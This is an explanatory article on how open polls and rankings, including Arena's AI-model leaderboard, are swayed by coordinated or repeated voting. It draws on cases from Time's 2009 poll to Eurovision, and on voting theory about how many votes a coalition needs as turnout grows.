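# Manipulating Crowd-Sourced Polls and Rankings: How the Effort Required Grows with Visibility

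## How votes become a ranking

An open poll is a vote that anyone who finds it can join, such as a question on a newspaper's website or a town's public vote to name a new ferry. The organiser does not select a sample of voters and checks little or nothing about who they are, so a group that wants a particular answer can add votes of its own. The public leaderboards that rank AI models work similarly. The best known belong to Arena, a company and website formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its ranking of text models on 22 November 2026.

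### Open polls, surveys and elections

In a sample survey, pollsters pick entries at random from a list that covers the population, such as addresses or telephone numbers, and contact only those. People with strong views cannot volunteer, and an interviewer can check that the person answering is the one selected. Because the pollsters know each person's chance of selection, they can also calculate how much the result is likely to differ from the opinion of the whole population.

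People choose whether to take part in an election, as they do in an open poll, but an election has a voter roll, a list of everyone with the right to vote. Officials check each voter against the roll and mark the name, so they can reject a second ballot under the same name. A party can drive its supporters to the polling station, but it cannot bring more voters than the roll lists.

An open poll has neither a random sample nor a list of eligible voters. Many sites allow one vote per browser, internet address or account, but one person can have several of each, and a whole office may share one address. The result reflects the views of the people who chose to vote, who tend to be those who care most, and more votes don't necessarily make it more representative. The absence of a limit on the number of possible votes matters more to anyone trying to change the result.

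### Counting, averaging and comparing

In most open polls, the option with the most votes wins. One extra vote changes the gap between two options by one, however many people have voted.

Sites that collect star ratings usually average them. If an item has n ratings with a mean of m, a new rating of s moves the mean by (s − m)/(n + 1). For a film with 100 ratings that average 4 stars out of 5, another 5-star rating raises the average by about 0.01, while a 1-star rating lowers it by about 0.03. Someone who gives an extreme score therefore moves the average more than someone who sincerely rates the film 4 stars, and a well-liked item is easier to pull down than to push up.

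Averages have another weakness, unrelated to manipulation, because people may give the same answer different scores. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked visitors to compare two answers because it would be hard for so many people to share one grading standard. The operators of TTS Arena, a similar leaderboard for synthetic speech, add in *Ranking* that listeners can pick the better of two clips more easily and reliably than they can score one clip alone.

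Turning the comparisons into a ranking requires a statistical model that accounts for the strength of each competitor's opponents. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, and a model that wins 80% of its battles against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins half against strong ones.

### One battle on Arena

A battle is a comparison of two models that begins when a visitor types a prompt. Arena's software picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every publicly available model typically has the same chance of selection, with adjustments such as a higher chance for new and leading ones. The visitor can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting. Chatbot Arena offered four voting buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is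 better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The names appear only after the vote. The software then draws two new models for the next reply, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

Hiding the names keeps visitors from voting on reputation. Arena's *FAQ* states that a vote cast after the names are visible does not count towards the ranking. On the same page, Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like.

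In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles that users had not requested. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes have counted since 12 May. The votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them. It also filters out votes where an answer revealed a model's identity, and votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The remaining votes go into a calculation over the whole record of battles.

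### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

That calculation rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

If A's strength a equals B's strength b, each has a probability of one half of winning. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change them. The odds that A wins, meaning the probability that it wins divided by the probability that it loses, are e^(a − b).

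The computer estimates the strengths from the results. For any set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of each recorded outcome, and the computer searches for the set that makes the whole record most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site. Chiang and colleagues also divide the weight of each battle by the chance that the site would show that pair, so a vote on a rare pair counts more than a vote on a common one. This keeps common pairs from dominating the ranking.

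Visitors to the leaderboard see larger numbers, because Arena reports strengths on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. On that scale 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

Multiplying a strength from the first formula by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adding a constant converts it to the chess scale. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes this step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, which gives the chess scale if the strengths are already in powers of ten instead of powers of e. The paper calls the change purely cosmetic because it doesn't affect any predicted win rate.

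Suppose one model leads another by 50 points. Then 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 is about 0.57, so the leader should win about 57 of 100 battles, counting each tie as half a win. The international chess federation's conversion table (FIDE, 2023) lists the same .57 for any lead between 47 and 53 points. Leads at the top of Arena's ranking can be much smaller. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. A 7-point lead implies about 51 wins in 100, a difference that someone reading the two models' answers would struggle to notice.

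Elo is also the name of a method for updating ratings, which Arena used at first. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published the first ranking in *Chatbot Arena* in May 2023, with nine models and about 4,700 votes. Each battle changed both models' ratings in proportion to the gap between the expected and the actual result. This method gives recent games more weight than old ones, which suits a chess player who improves with practice, but most AI models on the site are fixed versions, and the operators found that the ratings were unstable. They first averaged the ratings over 1,000 random reorderings of the battles, and in December 2023 LMSYS moved to Bradley–Terry, where the order of the battles makes no difference. A manipulator's burst of votes just before a journalist looks at the ranking therefore counts for no more than the same votes spread over a year.

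A single vote moves a rating less when more votes came before it. If models A and B have faced only each other, in 1,000 battles, and A has won 571 of them, A's fitted rating is 49.7 points higher than B's, and one more win raises the lead to 50.0. If they had met 100,000 times with the same share of wins, one more win would add about 0.003 points. In the real ranking, a battle between two models also slightly shifts the ratings of others that have faced the same opponents.

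The ratings are reliable only if two assumptions set out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) hold. The battles must be sampled without bias, and a chain of battles must connect every model with every other. The formula itself cannot distinguish a considered judgement from a vote cast to help a favourite.

### Turnout, margin and visibility

An honest vote follows the rules and reports the voter's preference, while an adversarial vote is meant to produce a particular result, regardless of which option the voter thinks is better. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) distinguishes genuine Arena users, who judge the quality of the answers, from adversarial users, who try to work out which model wrote which answer and vote accordingly.

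Here, turnout means the number of honest votes. The margin is the gap between an option and the one it must overtake, in votes or in rating points. Visibility is how many people notice a vote and its result. The three often rise together, since a poll that many people see collects many votes. Three rows from Arena's table of text models, with figures from autumn 2026, show that they don't always do so.

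| Place | Maker | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3 to 11 |

The model in sixth place had about twenty times as many votes as the leader. (The vote column only approximates turnout, because it includes any adversarial votes that the filters missed.) The most visible position in the ranking was therefore based on one of the smallest vote counts in the upper part of the table. People look for first place, and Arena's overview page gives the leader a separate panel at the top. Such a gap in votes can easily arise because votes accumulate with time on the site, and a new model can join the ranking once its rating has settled, which under Arena's policy takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

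The margins between models don't track the number of votes or visibility. The leader was 4 points ahead of second place, while the sixth-place model, despite its many votes, was 1 point behind fifth. The ± figure is the confidence interval, the range of ratings that fits the votes so far, and it shrinks as votes come in. Arena defines the rank spread as the range from the best to the worst place a model could hold given all the models' intervals. The leader's rank spread included third place.

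When scores are this close, the choice of what to sort by can also change the order. TTS Arena sorts its speech models by the bottom of the interval, so that a few lucky wins cannot put a new model at the top. Under that rule, the same votes would rank Google's second model, whose interval starts at 1517, just ahead of its first, whose interval starts at 1516.

### Where extra votes come from

Someone who wants to change a result can get many real people to vote the same way, for example when a fan club posts a link or an employer emails the staff. This is called coordinated voting, or brigading. One person can also vote repeatedly if the site allows it or fails to detect it. A rule of one vote per account is meant to prevent this, and the usual way around the rule is to use fake accounts, with one person or program controlling several identities. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

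Coordinated voting may break no rule. If a poll is open to everyone and allows one vote each, ten thousand fans who each vote once for the option they prefer have voted honestly, and the person who summoned them has done roughly what a political party does on polling day. The result may look nothing like the opinion of the site's usual readers, but an open poll is not designed to measure that. If people instead vote as they are told without caring which option is better, their votes are adversarial, although the poll's organiser would have trouble telling them apart from honest votes by looking at the totals.

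Arena's rules allow one visitor to cast a hundred votes, provided that each reflects a real comparison. But a call to support a particular model is hard to follow honestly, because voters cannot see which answer came from that model. They would have to identify it first and then vote for it regardless of how good the other answer was.

A more visible vote usually attracts more honest voters, so a fixed number of extra votes tends to matter less. But visibility also gives more people a reason to interfere, including companies that benefit commercially from a high place on an AI leaderboard. How do the number of votes needed, their cost and the effort that people actually spend change as a vote becomes more visible?

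## How organised groups sway open polls and contests

Campaigns to change the result of an open poll usually follow the same steps. Someone finds the poll and posts a call to vote in it, and others respond by voting by hand or with a program. The poll's organiser, who may not notice the campaign, then lets the result stand, removes some of the votes or cancels the poll. None of this takes much money or skill when the poll is small, but a campaign can fail at any step.

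### Finding a poll and calling for votes

To sway a poll, a group needs one that its members can vote in easily and whose result they care about, if only as a joke. A running total helps because members can see how far behind their option is. Somebody with an audience then has to ask for votes while there is still time, and include a link and a reason to vote.

Members of Free Republic, an American internet forum for conservative activists, routinely posted links to political polls on news sites, and other members voted in them. They called this "freeping", and in January 2003 the San Francisco news site SFGate ran an article on the practice under the headline "FReep This". The votes came mostly from real people who held the opinion they voted for. Nobody kept a total across all these polls. Editors usually let the results stand, often with a note that the poll was not scientific. The biologist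 PZ Myers, from the other side of American politics, sent readers of his blog Pharyngula to polls about religion and evolution in the same way.

A call can also attract people with no stake in the subject. In the summer of 2012, Walmart and a brand of energy strips promised to send the rapper Pitbull to whichever Walmart store gained the most likes on its Facebook page. David Thorpe, a writer for the *Boston Phoenix*, urged people to send him to Kodiak, a town of about 6,000 people on an Alaskan island. The store's page collected about 70,000 likes. These seem to have come from real people clicking once each, though very few can have lived in Kodiak. The organisers had not restricted the contest to local customers, and Pitbull flew to Kodiak that July.

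The joke was good and voting took one click, which probably explains much of the response. Calls to vote that require more effort, or that reach people who don't care, get few votes and leave little record, so nobody knows how often such calls fail.

### Voting by hand and by program

People who vote by hand get bored, particularly if they have to register or vote repeatedly. A program can vote all night, but it tends to leave patterns that people do not, and it stops working when the organiser changes the page.

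Both kinds of voting helped to decide *Time* magazine's 2009 online poll of the world's most influential people. Readers rated each candidate from 1 to 100, and the site ranked candidates by their average rating. Users of the anonymous message board 4chan backed its founder, Christopher Poole, a 21-year-old known online as moot. He came first with 16,794,368 votes and an average of 90, ahead of Barack Obama, Vladimir Putin and Oprah Winfrey. If every rating had been either 100 or 1, an average of 90 would have required about nine 100s for every 1.

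The users then arranged the first 21 names so that their initials spelled "marblecake also the game", a pair of in-jokes. This meant holding twenty other candidates in exact places, raising some and lowering others. Paul Lamere, a software developer who corresponded with participants, described how they wrote programs to submit ratings and adapted them as *Time*'s staff added checks. When the staff introduced a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, participants solved the puzzles and continued voting by hand. Most of the votes were therefore repeats cast by programs, with repeats cast by hand towards the end.

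*Time* reported that its technicians had stopped several attempts to hack the vote, but it published the ranking with Poole at the top. "Doubting the results is kind of the point," said Josh Tyrangiel, the website's managing editor. The stakes were low because the magazine's editors chose the official list of influential people themselves.

### What organisers notice, and what they do about it

Campaigns are easiest to spot when they produce more votes than there are people who could have an opinion. *The Promise*, a 2016 film about the Armenian genocide, had more than 80,000 ratings on the film site IMDb after only three screenings. Many were either 1 or 10 out of 10, so both supporters and opponents of the film appear to have organised. A campaign of a few hundred votes in a poll of several thousand leaves much less evidence for the people running the poll.

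Major League Baseball lets fans choose the starting players for its annual All-Star Game. In 2015 it moved the ballot entirely online and allowed 35 votes per email address. By mid-June, players from the Kansas City Royals led at eight of the nine positions in the American League. Among them was the second baseman Omar Infante, who was having a very poor season. Bob Bowman, who ran the league's internet business, told Yahoo Sports that the league had cancelled between 60 and 65 million votes that it suspected were improper, out of more than 300 million cast by then.

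The remaining votes included many permitted repeats from real and very keen supporters. The cancelled votes were suspected fakes or repeats beyond the limit. In the final count, four Royals won places, and José Altuve of Houston overtook Infante. News coverage of the Royals' lead had probably helped by giving fans of other teams a reason to vote, and any campaign that attracts attention before a poll closes can increase opposing turnout in this way.

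In 1957, Cincinnati fans elected local players to seven of the eight positions in the vote for baseball's National League All-Star team, helped by a newspaper that printed ballots already filled in. The commissioner, Ford Frick, replaced two of those players with Willie Mays and Hank Aaron, and baseball took the vote away from fans until 1970.

The most drastic response is to cancel the whole contest. In 2013 the Boston radio station Kiss 108 offered listeners a chance to meet the singer Taylor Swift, and 4chan users pushed a man they had chosen as a prank to the top of the vote. The station cancelled the contest when it learned of the interference, and nobody won the prize. Organisers hesitate to do this partly because honest voters lose their contest too, and partly because a funny or scandalous result brings publicity. When the prize is something like a rapper's visit to Alaska, the organiser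 may be happy to award it.

### Eurovision: a visible contest made of smaller votes

The Eurovision Song Contest, run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the most visible public votes. Viewers pay for each vote and cannot vote for their own country. The organisers count the votes from each country separately and give 12 points to the song with the most, 10 to the next, and 8 down to 1 to the following eight. A country where few people vote therefore awards as many points as one where many do. A jury of music professionals in each country awards a second set of points.

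Israel's government began to campaign openly for the public's points at Eurovision in 2024. Wiwibloggs (2025), a Eurovision news site, quoted the foreign ministry as admitting that it had "acted among friendly audiences to increase voting". The ministry used online advertising, a billboard in Times Square and its diplomatic missions across Europe. Israel's song came second in the public vote that year, with 323 points, and fifth overall. According to That Eurovision Site's *New York Times investigation reveals internal Eurovision concerns over Israel’s participation* (2026), the *New York Times* later reported that the advertising cost more than $800,000 and that one budget item mentioned "vote promotion".

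Eurovision News Spotlight (2025), the EBU's fact-checking network, reported in *Israeli government agency paid for adverts targeting Eurovision Song Contest public vote* that it had traced advertisements on Google's services to the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. The advertisements came from a YouTube channel with 89 videos, in which Israel's 2025 entrant, Yuval Raphael, asked viewers in 35 countries, in their own languages, to vote for her. The videos included a reminder that viewers could vote up to 20 times, the limit at the time, and Israeli embassies repeated the message. Raphael received 60 points from the juries and 297 from the public, the highest public score, and finished second to Austria.

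Broadcasters in Spain, Ireland, Belgium and Finland objected, according to Brussels Signal (2025). The Journal reported that Spain's RTVE asked for an investigation and Ireland's RTÉ asked for a breakdown of the votes. Brussels Signal also reported that about ten times as many votes came from Spain in the final as in the semi-final, but the increase proves little because a final draws a larger audience.

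The Spanish count shows how small one of these national votes can be. Israel received over 47,000 votes there and second-placed Ukraine about 9,620, according to *New York Times* figures reported by Siasat. The newspaper calculated, as ESCToday reported, that 2,379 people voting 20 times each could have produced Israel's whole Spanish total, and that 482 such people would have been enough to beat Ukraine. Coming second in the Spanish public vote would have given Israel two points fewer and dropped it to third overall, because it finished only one point ahead of Estonia.

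This arithmetic gives the smallest number of people who could have produced the result. The same total could have come from 47,000 people voting once each. Israel's actual lead over Ukraine in Spain was about 38,000 votes, so either its support was fairly broad or it had many more than 482 heavy voters.

The EBU stood by the result. Martin Green, the contest's director, told Spotlight that the company running the vote had confirmed a valid result in every country, that staff had checked for suspicious patterns, and that the rules let broadcasters and others promote their songs. Spotlight found no irregularities. It also noted advertising for entries from Malta, Greece, Albania, Poland, Armenia and France, some of which did not ask for votes. In Ynet's *How Israel ‘co-opted’ Eurovision*, Green conceded that the Israeli campaign had been excessive but said it had not affected the result. Ynet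 reported no evidence of bots.

Green's assurance addresses the charge of forged votes better than that of influence. A person who pays for 20 votes and casts them all for one song produces 20 valid votes, which a fraud check should accept. Measuring the campaign's effect would require knowing how many people used all their votes and for whom. Ynet reported that the organisers commissioned no full outside investigation, that the contest's governing body received only summary figures, and that the full totals remain confidential. The evidence therefore suggests that real people cast the votes, many of them probably voting repeatedly within the limit, but the proportion of repeat votes is unknown.

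### What Eurovision changed and what it has proposed

The EBU announced new rules in November 2025. It cut the limit for each payment method from 20 votes to 10 and brought juries back to the semi-finals (RTÉ, *Eurovision issues formal warning to Israeli broadcaster*, 2026). The EBU (2025) also promised better technical measures against coordinated or fraudulent voting. Another rule, quoted by SBS, bars broadcasters and artists from taking part in third-party promotional campaigns "that could influence the voting outcome".

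The new limit of ten votes applied separately to each payment method, so a viewer who paid online, by text message and by phone could cast 30 votes, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Beating Ukraine's 2025 total in Spain would have taken 963 people casting ten votes each, but only 321 casting 30. Supporters who used all three methods could therefore cast more than the 20 votes each that the *New York Times* had assumed.

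A few days before the 2026 contest in Vienna, Israel's entrant, Noam Bettan, published videos with the instruction "vote 10 times for Israel". Green had the broadcaster, KAN, take them down and sent it a formal warning. KAN replied that it followed all the rules, and that the singer's close team had made the videos on its own initiative, without prohibited funding, much as other contestants did. The EBU accepted that the videos were not part of a large third-party campaign. Green added that so many people vote that such activity could not affect the overall result. That may well be true of a few videos that were online briefly, but the general argument is weak, because the organisers award points country by country, and a large vote across Europe does not raise the turnout in Spain.

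Bulgaria won Eurovision in 2026. The broadcasters of Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Iceland and Slovenia had stayed away in the dispute over Israel's participation. In August the EBU wrote to its members that "mobilised bloc voting" had persisted even without major paid campaigns. It blamed the geopolitical climate for votes cast "for reasons that have very little to do with their performances". The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet obtained the letter, and ESCXTRA's *EBU exploring changes to public voting for Eurovision 2027* (2026) summarised it. The EBU proposed to make people vote for more than one song and to move the whole vote online, and hoped to do both in time for 2027. The first rule would be easier to enforce online, because a phone line receives votes one at a time and cannot easily reject a caller's first vote if no second one follows.

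Under a decision made the same month, winning no longer guarantees a country the right to host the next contest if it is at war or in a wider security crisis (Connor, 2026, *Eurovision bars countries at war from hosting*).

By December, the voting proposal was more precise and had a slower timetable. Aussievision's *Eurovision could introduce major changes to public voting by 2028* (2026) describes a version in which each viewer would vote only once, ranking three songs to give them 12, 10 and 8 points. The three votes together would cost at most €1.99, or €4.99 for viewers outside the participating countries. Telephone voting would end by 2028, after a transitional year in 2027 when the EBU would consider each broadcaster's case separately. The technical obstacle looks modest, since 31 of the 35 broadcasters already offered online voting in 2026. Broadcasters have until 8 January 2027 to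 reply. As of early December, the EBU had not adopted the plan or, according to Eurovision Ireland's *#EBU* (2026), officially confirmed it.

If adopted, the single ballot would probably limit organised voting more than the ranking would. At present, a devoted supporter can give a song ten votes or more where a casual viewer gives one. Under the proposal, both would give their favourite 12 points. The supporter would also have to award 18 points to rivals, but if a bloc's members spread those points across some two dozen other songs, each rival would gain less than one point per ballot on average. This assumes that the website can tell voters apart. People could still choose a song for political reasons, and a large bloc would still do well.

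### When mobilising supporters is a fair defence

Defenders of the Israeli campaign argue that it did what every contestant does. The New York Sun's *'That's How the Contest Works'* takes its title from that reply. Green told Reuters, in an interview that Cyprus Mail carried, that all countries ask emigrants for support and that "we are the Olympics of music". On a *Times of Israel* blog, Sagit Alkobi Fishman called the figure of a few hundred voters arithmetically true but rhetorically misleading, because it applies to every contestant.

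She is right that the figure shows a weakness in the rules, not wrongdoing. The limit of 20 applied to everyone, and any country with a few hundred committed supporters in Spain could have used it. Political sympathy has helped other entries too. Ukraine won in 2022, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion, with 439 points from the public.

The comparison with ordinary campaigning works best where each supporter counts once, as in an election. If each supporter may vote 20 times, the result depends on how many supporters there are and how many of them are willing to pay and keep voting. A campaign that reminds people of the limit mainly changes how many are willing to do so. The reminder broke no rule in 2025, but by 2026 the EBU considered a direct call to cast all ten votes for one entry contrary to both the rules and the spirit of the contest. After that, such appeals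 were harder to defend as ordinary campaigning.

What the organiser asked also matters. Free Republic's members voted honestly, and their mobilisation was fair as a show of strength. The result became misleading when a news site or a politician presented it as public opinion. Thorpe's followers sincerely wanted Pitbull to go to Alaska, and the rules required nothing more, even if the sponsors had hoped to find out where his fans lived. Eurovision viewers who vote out of loyalty to a country, without caring which song is better, cast adversarial votes in the sense used here, as many neighbours and emigrants do every year. The organised slates at the 2015 Hugo Awards, a set of science-fiction prizes, led to much the same argument among people who had all paid for the right to vote.

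No version of the defence covers votes that the rules forbid. The programs that filled *Time*'s poll did not mobilise anybody, and neither does a person who opens a hundred email accounts to vote in a baseball ballot. An organiser that can find such votes can act without judging anyone's motives. Juan Moreno-Ternero, an economist who has studied Eurovision's voting, said in the Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail that every voting rule is open to manipulation. Changing the rules can still make manipulation more expensive or force campaigners to find more people.

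### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

These cases became known for reasons largely unrelated to how common such manipulation is. 4chan's users wanted people to know what they had done and enjoyed hiding a message in the ranking. The Kodiak case made a good story. Baseball's officials had the records and chose to discuss them, and reporters follow Eurovision all year. Someone who wins a local "best restaurant" award with 60 extra votes has good reason to keep quiet, and the organiser may never check.

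Suppose that in one year groups manipulate 100 obscure polls and 10 famous ones, and the public learns of 1 obscure case and 8 famous ones. Most known cases would then involve famous polls, although groups manipulated ten times as many obscure ones. These numbers are invented, but whenever manipulation is much more likely to be discovered in famous polls, the record overstates their share of cases. Counting known cases therefore cannot show whether groups target famous polls more often, or how often they succeed.

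The record also overrepresents crude methods, because people notice millions of automated votes or an absurd winner but not a few dozen plausible votes for a plausible winner. Even within Eurovision, outsiders can calculate whether a few hundred people would have been enough to sway the vote in Spain only because its vote totals became public. They cannot do this for countries whose totals stay confidential.

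## How many votes it takes to change a result

Ukraine trailed Israel by about 38,000 votes in the Spanish public vote. It would have needed the same number of extra votes to win if turnout had been ten times higher and the gap unchanged. Turnout matters because it affects how large the gap is likely to be. The gap grows in proportion to turnout if the leader's percentage lead stays the same, but only with the square root of turnout if voters are evenly divided and decide independently of each other.

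### A fixed percentage lead

Suppose n people vote honestly and the leader is ahead of a rival by a share d of the votes, a margin of dn votes. Each vote that a manipulator adds for the rival reduces the margin by one, so dn added votes produce a tie and one more puts the rival ahead. Switching a vote from the leader to the rival reduces the margin by two, so just over dn/2 switched votes are enough.

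If one option leads 55% to 45% in a poll of 200 people, the count is 110 to 90, and the rival needs 21 added votes or 11 switched ones to win. With the same split in a poll of 2 million, it needs 200,001 added votes or 100,001 switched ones. Changing the larger poll's result takes about ten thousand times as many votes, although the added votes make up between 9% and 10% of the final total in both polls.

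A fake account can only add a vote, which narrows the leader's margin by one. Persuading one of the leader's supporters to switch sides narrows it by two, but is usually harder than creating an account.

### Evenly divided voters

Suppose that n people vote between two equally popular options, A and B, and that each vote is like the toss of a fair coin. If each vote for A counts as +1 and each vote for B as −1, the sum is A's lead. Each vote has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent votes add up, so the lead has a variance of n. Its standard deviation, which measures the lead's typical size, is √n.

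Chance alone therefore produces a lead of about 14 votes in a poll of 200 and about 1,414 in a poll of 2 million. The second lead is a hundred times larger in votes, but it is only 0.07% of turnout, compared with 7% for the first. The lead is smaller than √n in roughly two out of three such polls, and smaller than 2√n in 95% of them. A manipulator who must commit to a number of votes before knowing the count could prepare about 2,800 for the poll of 2 million and expect to overturn nearly any lead that chance produced.

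A large, close poll can take fewer added votes to overturn than a much smaller one with a clear lead. In a poll of 20,000 people with a 10-point lead, the second-place option needs 2,001 added votes to win. That is more than the typical margin in an evenly divided poll of 2 million people.

### Theorems about coalitions

Most votes offer more than two options, and some ask people to rank them. Researchers have studied mathematically how large a coalition, a group that votes together to make a particular option win, must be to succeed in such votes. The square root of turnout is important there too.

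Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, studied scoring rules, which give a set number of points to each place in a voter's ranking. An ordinary poll is the simplest case, with one point for the voter's favourite and none for the rest. They proved that if a coalition of manipulators grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of honest voters, the chance that it can affect the result falls towards zero as n increases.

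The proof uses the same idea as the coin-toss example. The gap between two options is a sum of independent contributions from all the honest voters, so it spreads over a range of at least the order of √n. A coalition of k people can close only gaps up to a fixed multiple of k, and the chance that the gap is that small is at most of the order of k/√n. With a hundred extra votes, a manipulator would almost certainly decide an evenly divided poll of 200 people. In an evenly divided poll of 2 million, the same hundred votes would put a trailing option ahead only about 6% of the time.

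Procaccia and Rosenschein also considered coalitions that grow faster than √n but still become a negligible share of the voters. If two or more options tie for the highest expected score, such a coalition can almost always choose the winner from among them. If one option's expected score is higher than all the others, say by 10 points, the coalition almost always fails, because the favourite's total lead grows in proportion to n and the coalition grows more slowly.

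Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the analysis to a class that contains almost every common voting rule, including those that eliminate the weakest option in each round. They also showed that if a coalition grows no faster than n^p, where n is the number of voters and p is below 1/2, its chance of success is at most of the order of n^(p − 1/2). If p is 1/4 and the electorate becomes ten thousand times as large, the coalition can have ten times as many members, but the upper limit on its chance of success falls by a factor of ten.

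Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that when a coalition has c√n members in a poll of n voters, its chance of success rises smoothly from zero to one as c increases, with no sharp threshold. In the coin-toss poll of 2 million, 141 added votes would overturn a deficit about 8% of the time, 707 votes 38% of the time, and 1,414 votes 68% of the time. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, had found the same kind of curve in simulations of the veto rule, under which each voter names one option to oppose. Elections of different sizes followed the same curve when he plotted the chance of success against the coalition's size divided by √n.

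These theorems depend on several assumptions:

- **For small coalitions,** Procaccia and Rosenschein assume a fixed number of options and honest voters who decide independently, with at least a little randomness in each vote.
- **For larger coalitions,** they also assume that every honest voter has the same probability of casting any given vote.
- **For the smooth transition,** Mossel and colleagues assume all of this, and add that the rule treats voters equally, that any ranking of the options may occur, and that every option keeps a real chance of winning however many people vote.

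Procaccia and Rosenschein's last assumption excludes clear favourites, which is why a large enough coalition in their model can make any option win. They also assume the coalition sees all the honest votes before it acts. A real group has to guess those votes, so it would do worse.

Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, combined the proportional and square-root thresholds in one theorem that covers adding, removing and switching votes. If n honest voters decide independently and with the same probabilities, and n is large, the number of changes a manipulator needs is almost always zero, on the order of √n, on the order of n, or infinite. It is zero when the preferred option is already winning, and infinite when the available changes cannot help, as when someone who wants B to beat A can only remove votes for C. Xia left open which case is most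 common and how many people must vote before the pattern appears.

### How independent are real voters?

The square-root threshold depends heavily on people voting independently. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this assumption on real elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If votes were like coin tosses, the winner's percentage lead would be proportional to n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters. In the state results of American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. Elections to Congress and state legislatures, and national elections in Europe, also gave exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5. Gelman and his colleagues suggested about −0.1 as a rough description of all the data.

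Their explanation is that a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, so their votes do not cancel out as coin tosses do. To check this, they removed the national swing from the presidential results, then randomly shuffled congressional districts into imaginary states to remove regional patterns too. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if people voted independently.

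An exponent of −0.1 for the percentage lead means that the lead in votes grows as n^0.9. At that rate, a lead of 14 votes in a poll of 200 becomes about 56,000 votes in a poll of 2 million, or 2.8% of turnout. If votes were coin tosses, the lead would grow to 1,414 votes.

Slinko, in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, reached a similar conclusion from a different assumption about voters. He assumed that every possible set of vote totals was equally likely, so with two options a 90–10 split would be as likely as a 50–50 one. Voters would then tend to agree more than if they tossed coins. He proved that, under this assumption, the chance that k of n voters can change the result is at most a constant times k/n, where the constant depends on the number of options. A coalition must therefore grow in proportion to the electorate to keep a reasonable chance of success. With two options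 and 2 million voters, the lead would be 100 votes or fewer in only about one poll in 20,000, compared with about one in 18 if the voters tossed coins.

Neither assumption describes elections exactly, but data from many countries are closer to Slinko's. Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024), in *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, collected results from 34 countries and compared them with a simple model. In the model each of three candidates receives a random level of popularity, and voters choose among them with the resulting probabilities. When turnout is large, the winner's margin divided by turnout has the same distribution however many people vote. The average lead is

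1/2 + ln(9 × 3^(1/4)/16)

of turnout, which is about 20%. That would be 40 votes in a poll of 200 and about 400,000 in a poll of 2 million.

The model reproduced the spread of margins both in Indian polling booths of around a thousand voters and in constituencies of around a million. Results from Belarus and Ethiopia deviated strongly from the model, which the authors treat as a possible sign of malpractice. The authors divided the observed margins by their average before comparing them with the model, so the good fit supports the link between margin and turnout better than it supports the figure of 20%.

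In this model, about one contest in twenty ends with a lead of less than 1% of turnout, whether a thousand people vote or a million. A manipulator who can choose among many large votes and see their running totals may therefore find one that takes relatively few extra votes to change.

Votes in open polls are probably less independent than votes in elections, because a single link can bring in a thousand people who agree with each other. Early voters may also influence later ones. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) summarizes experiments in which people who could see others' choices tended to follow them, so that small early differences grew. If that happens in a poll, a few early votes from a manipulator may attract honest ones, and the manipulator needs fewer votes than the final margin suggests. A lead can also attract opposing votes. In the 2015 baseball vote, the Kansas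 City players' lead seems to have brought out the fans of other teams.

If only a poll's turnout is known, it is better to guess that the number of votes needed to change the result grows nearly in proportion to turnout than to guess that it grows with the square root of turnout. The square root is a reasonable guide when two options are evenly matched and the voters have little contact with each other.

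### Average scores

On a site that ranks items by their average score, suppose that an item has n ratings with a mean of m, the highest possible score is M, and someone wants to raise the mean by D. After k additional top scores, the new mean must satisfy

(nm + kM)/(n + k) = m + D

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in k gives

k = nD/(M − m − D)

which the manipulator rounds up to a whole number. Raising an average of 4.0 to 4.2 on a five-star scale takes 0.2n/0.8 top scores, a quarter of the existing number. That is 13 for an item with 50 ratings and 1,250 for one with 5,000.

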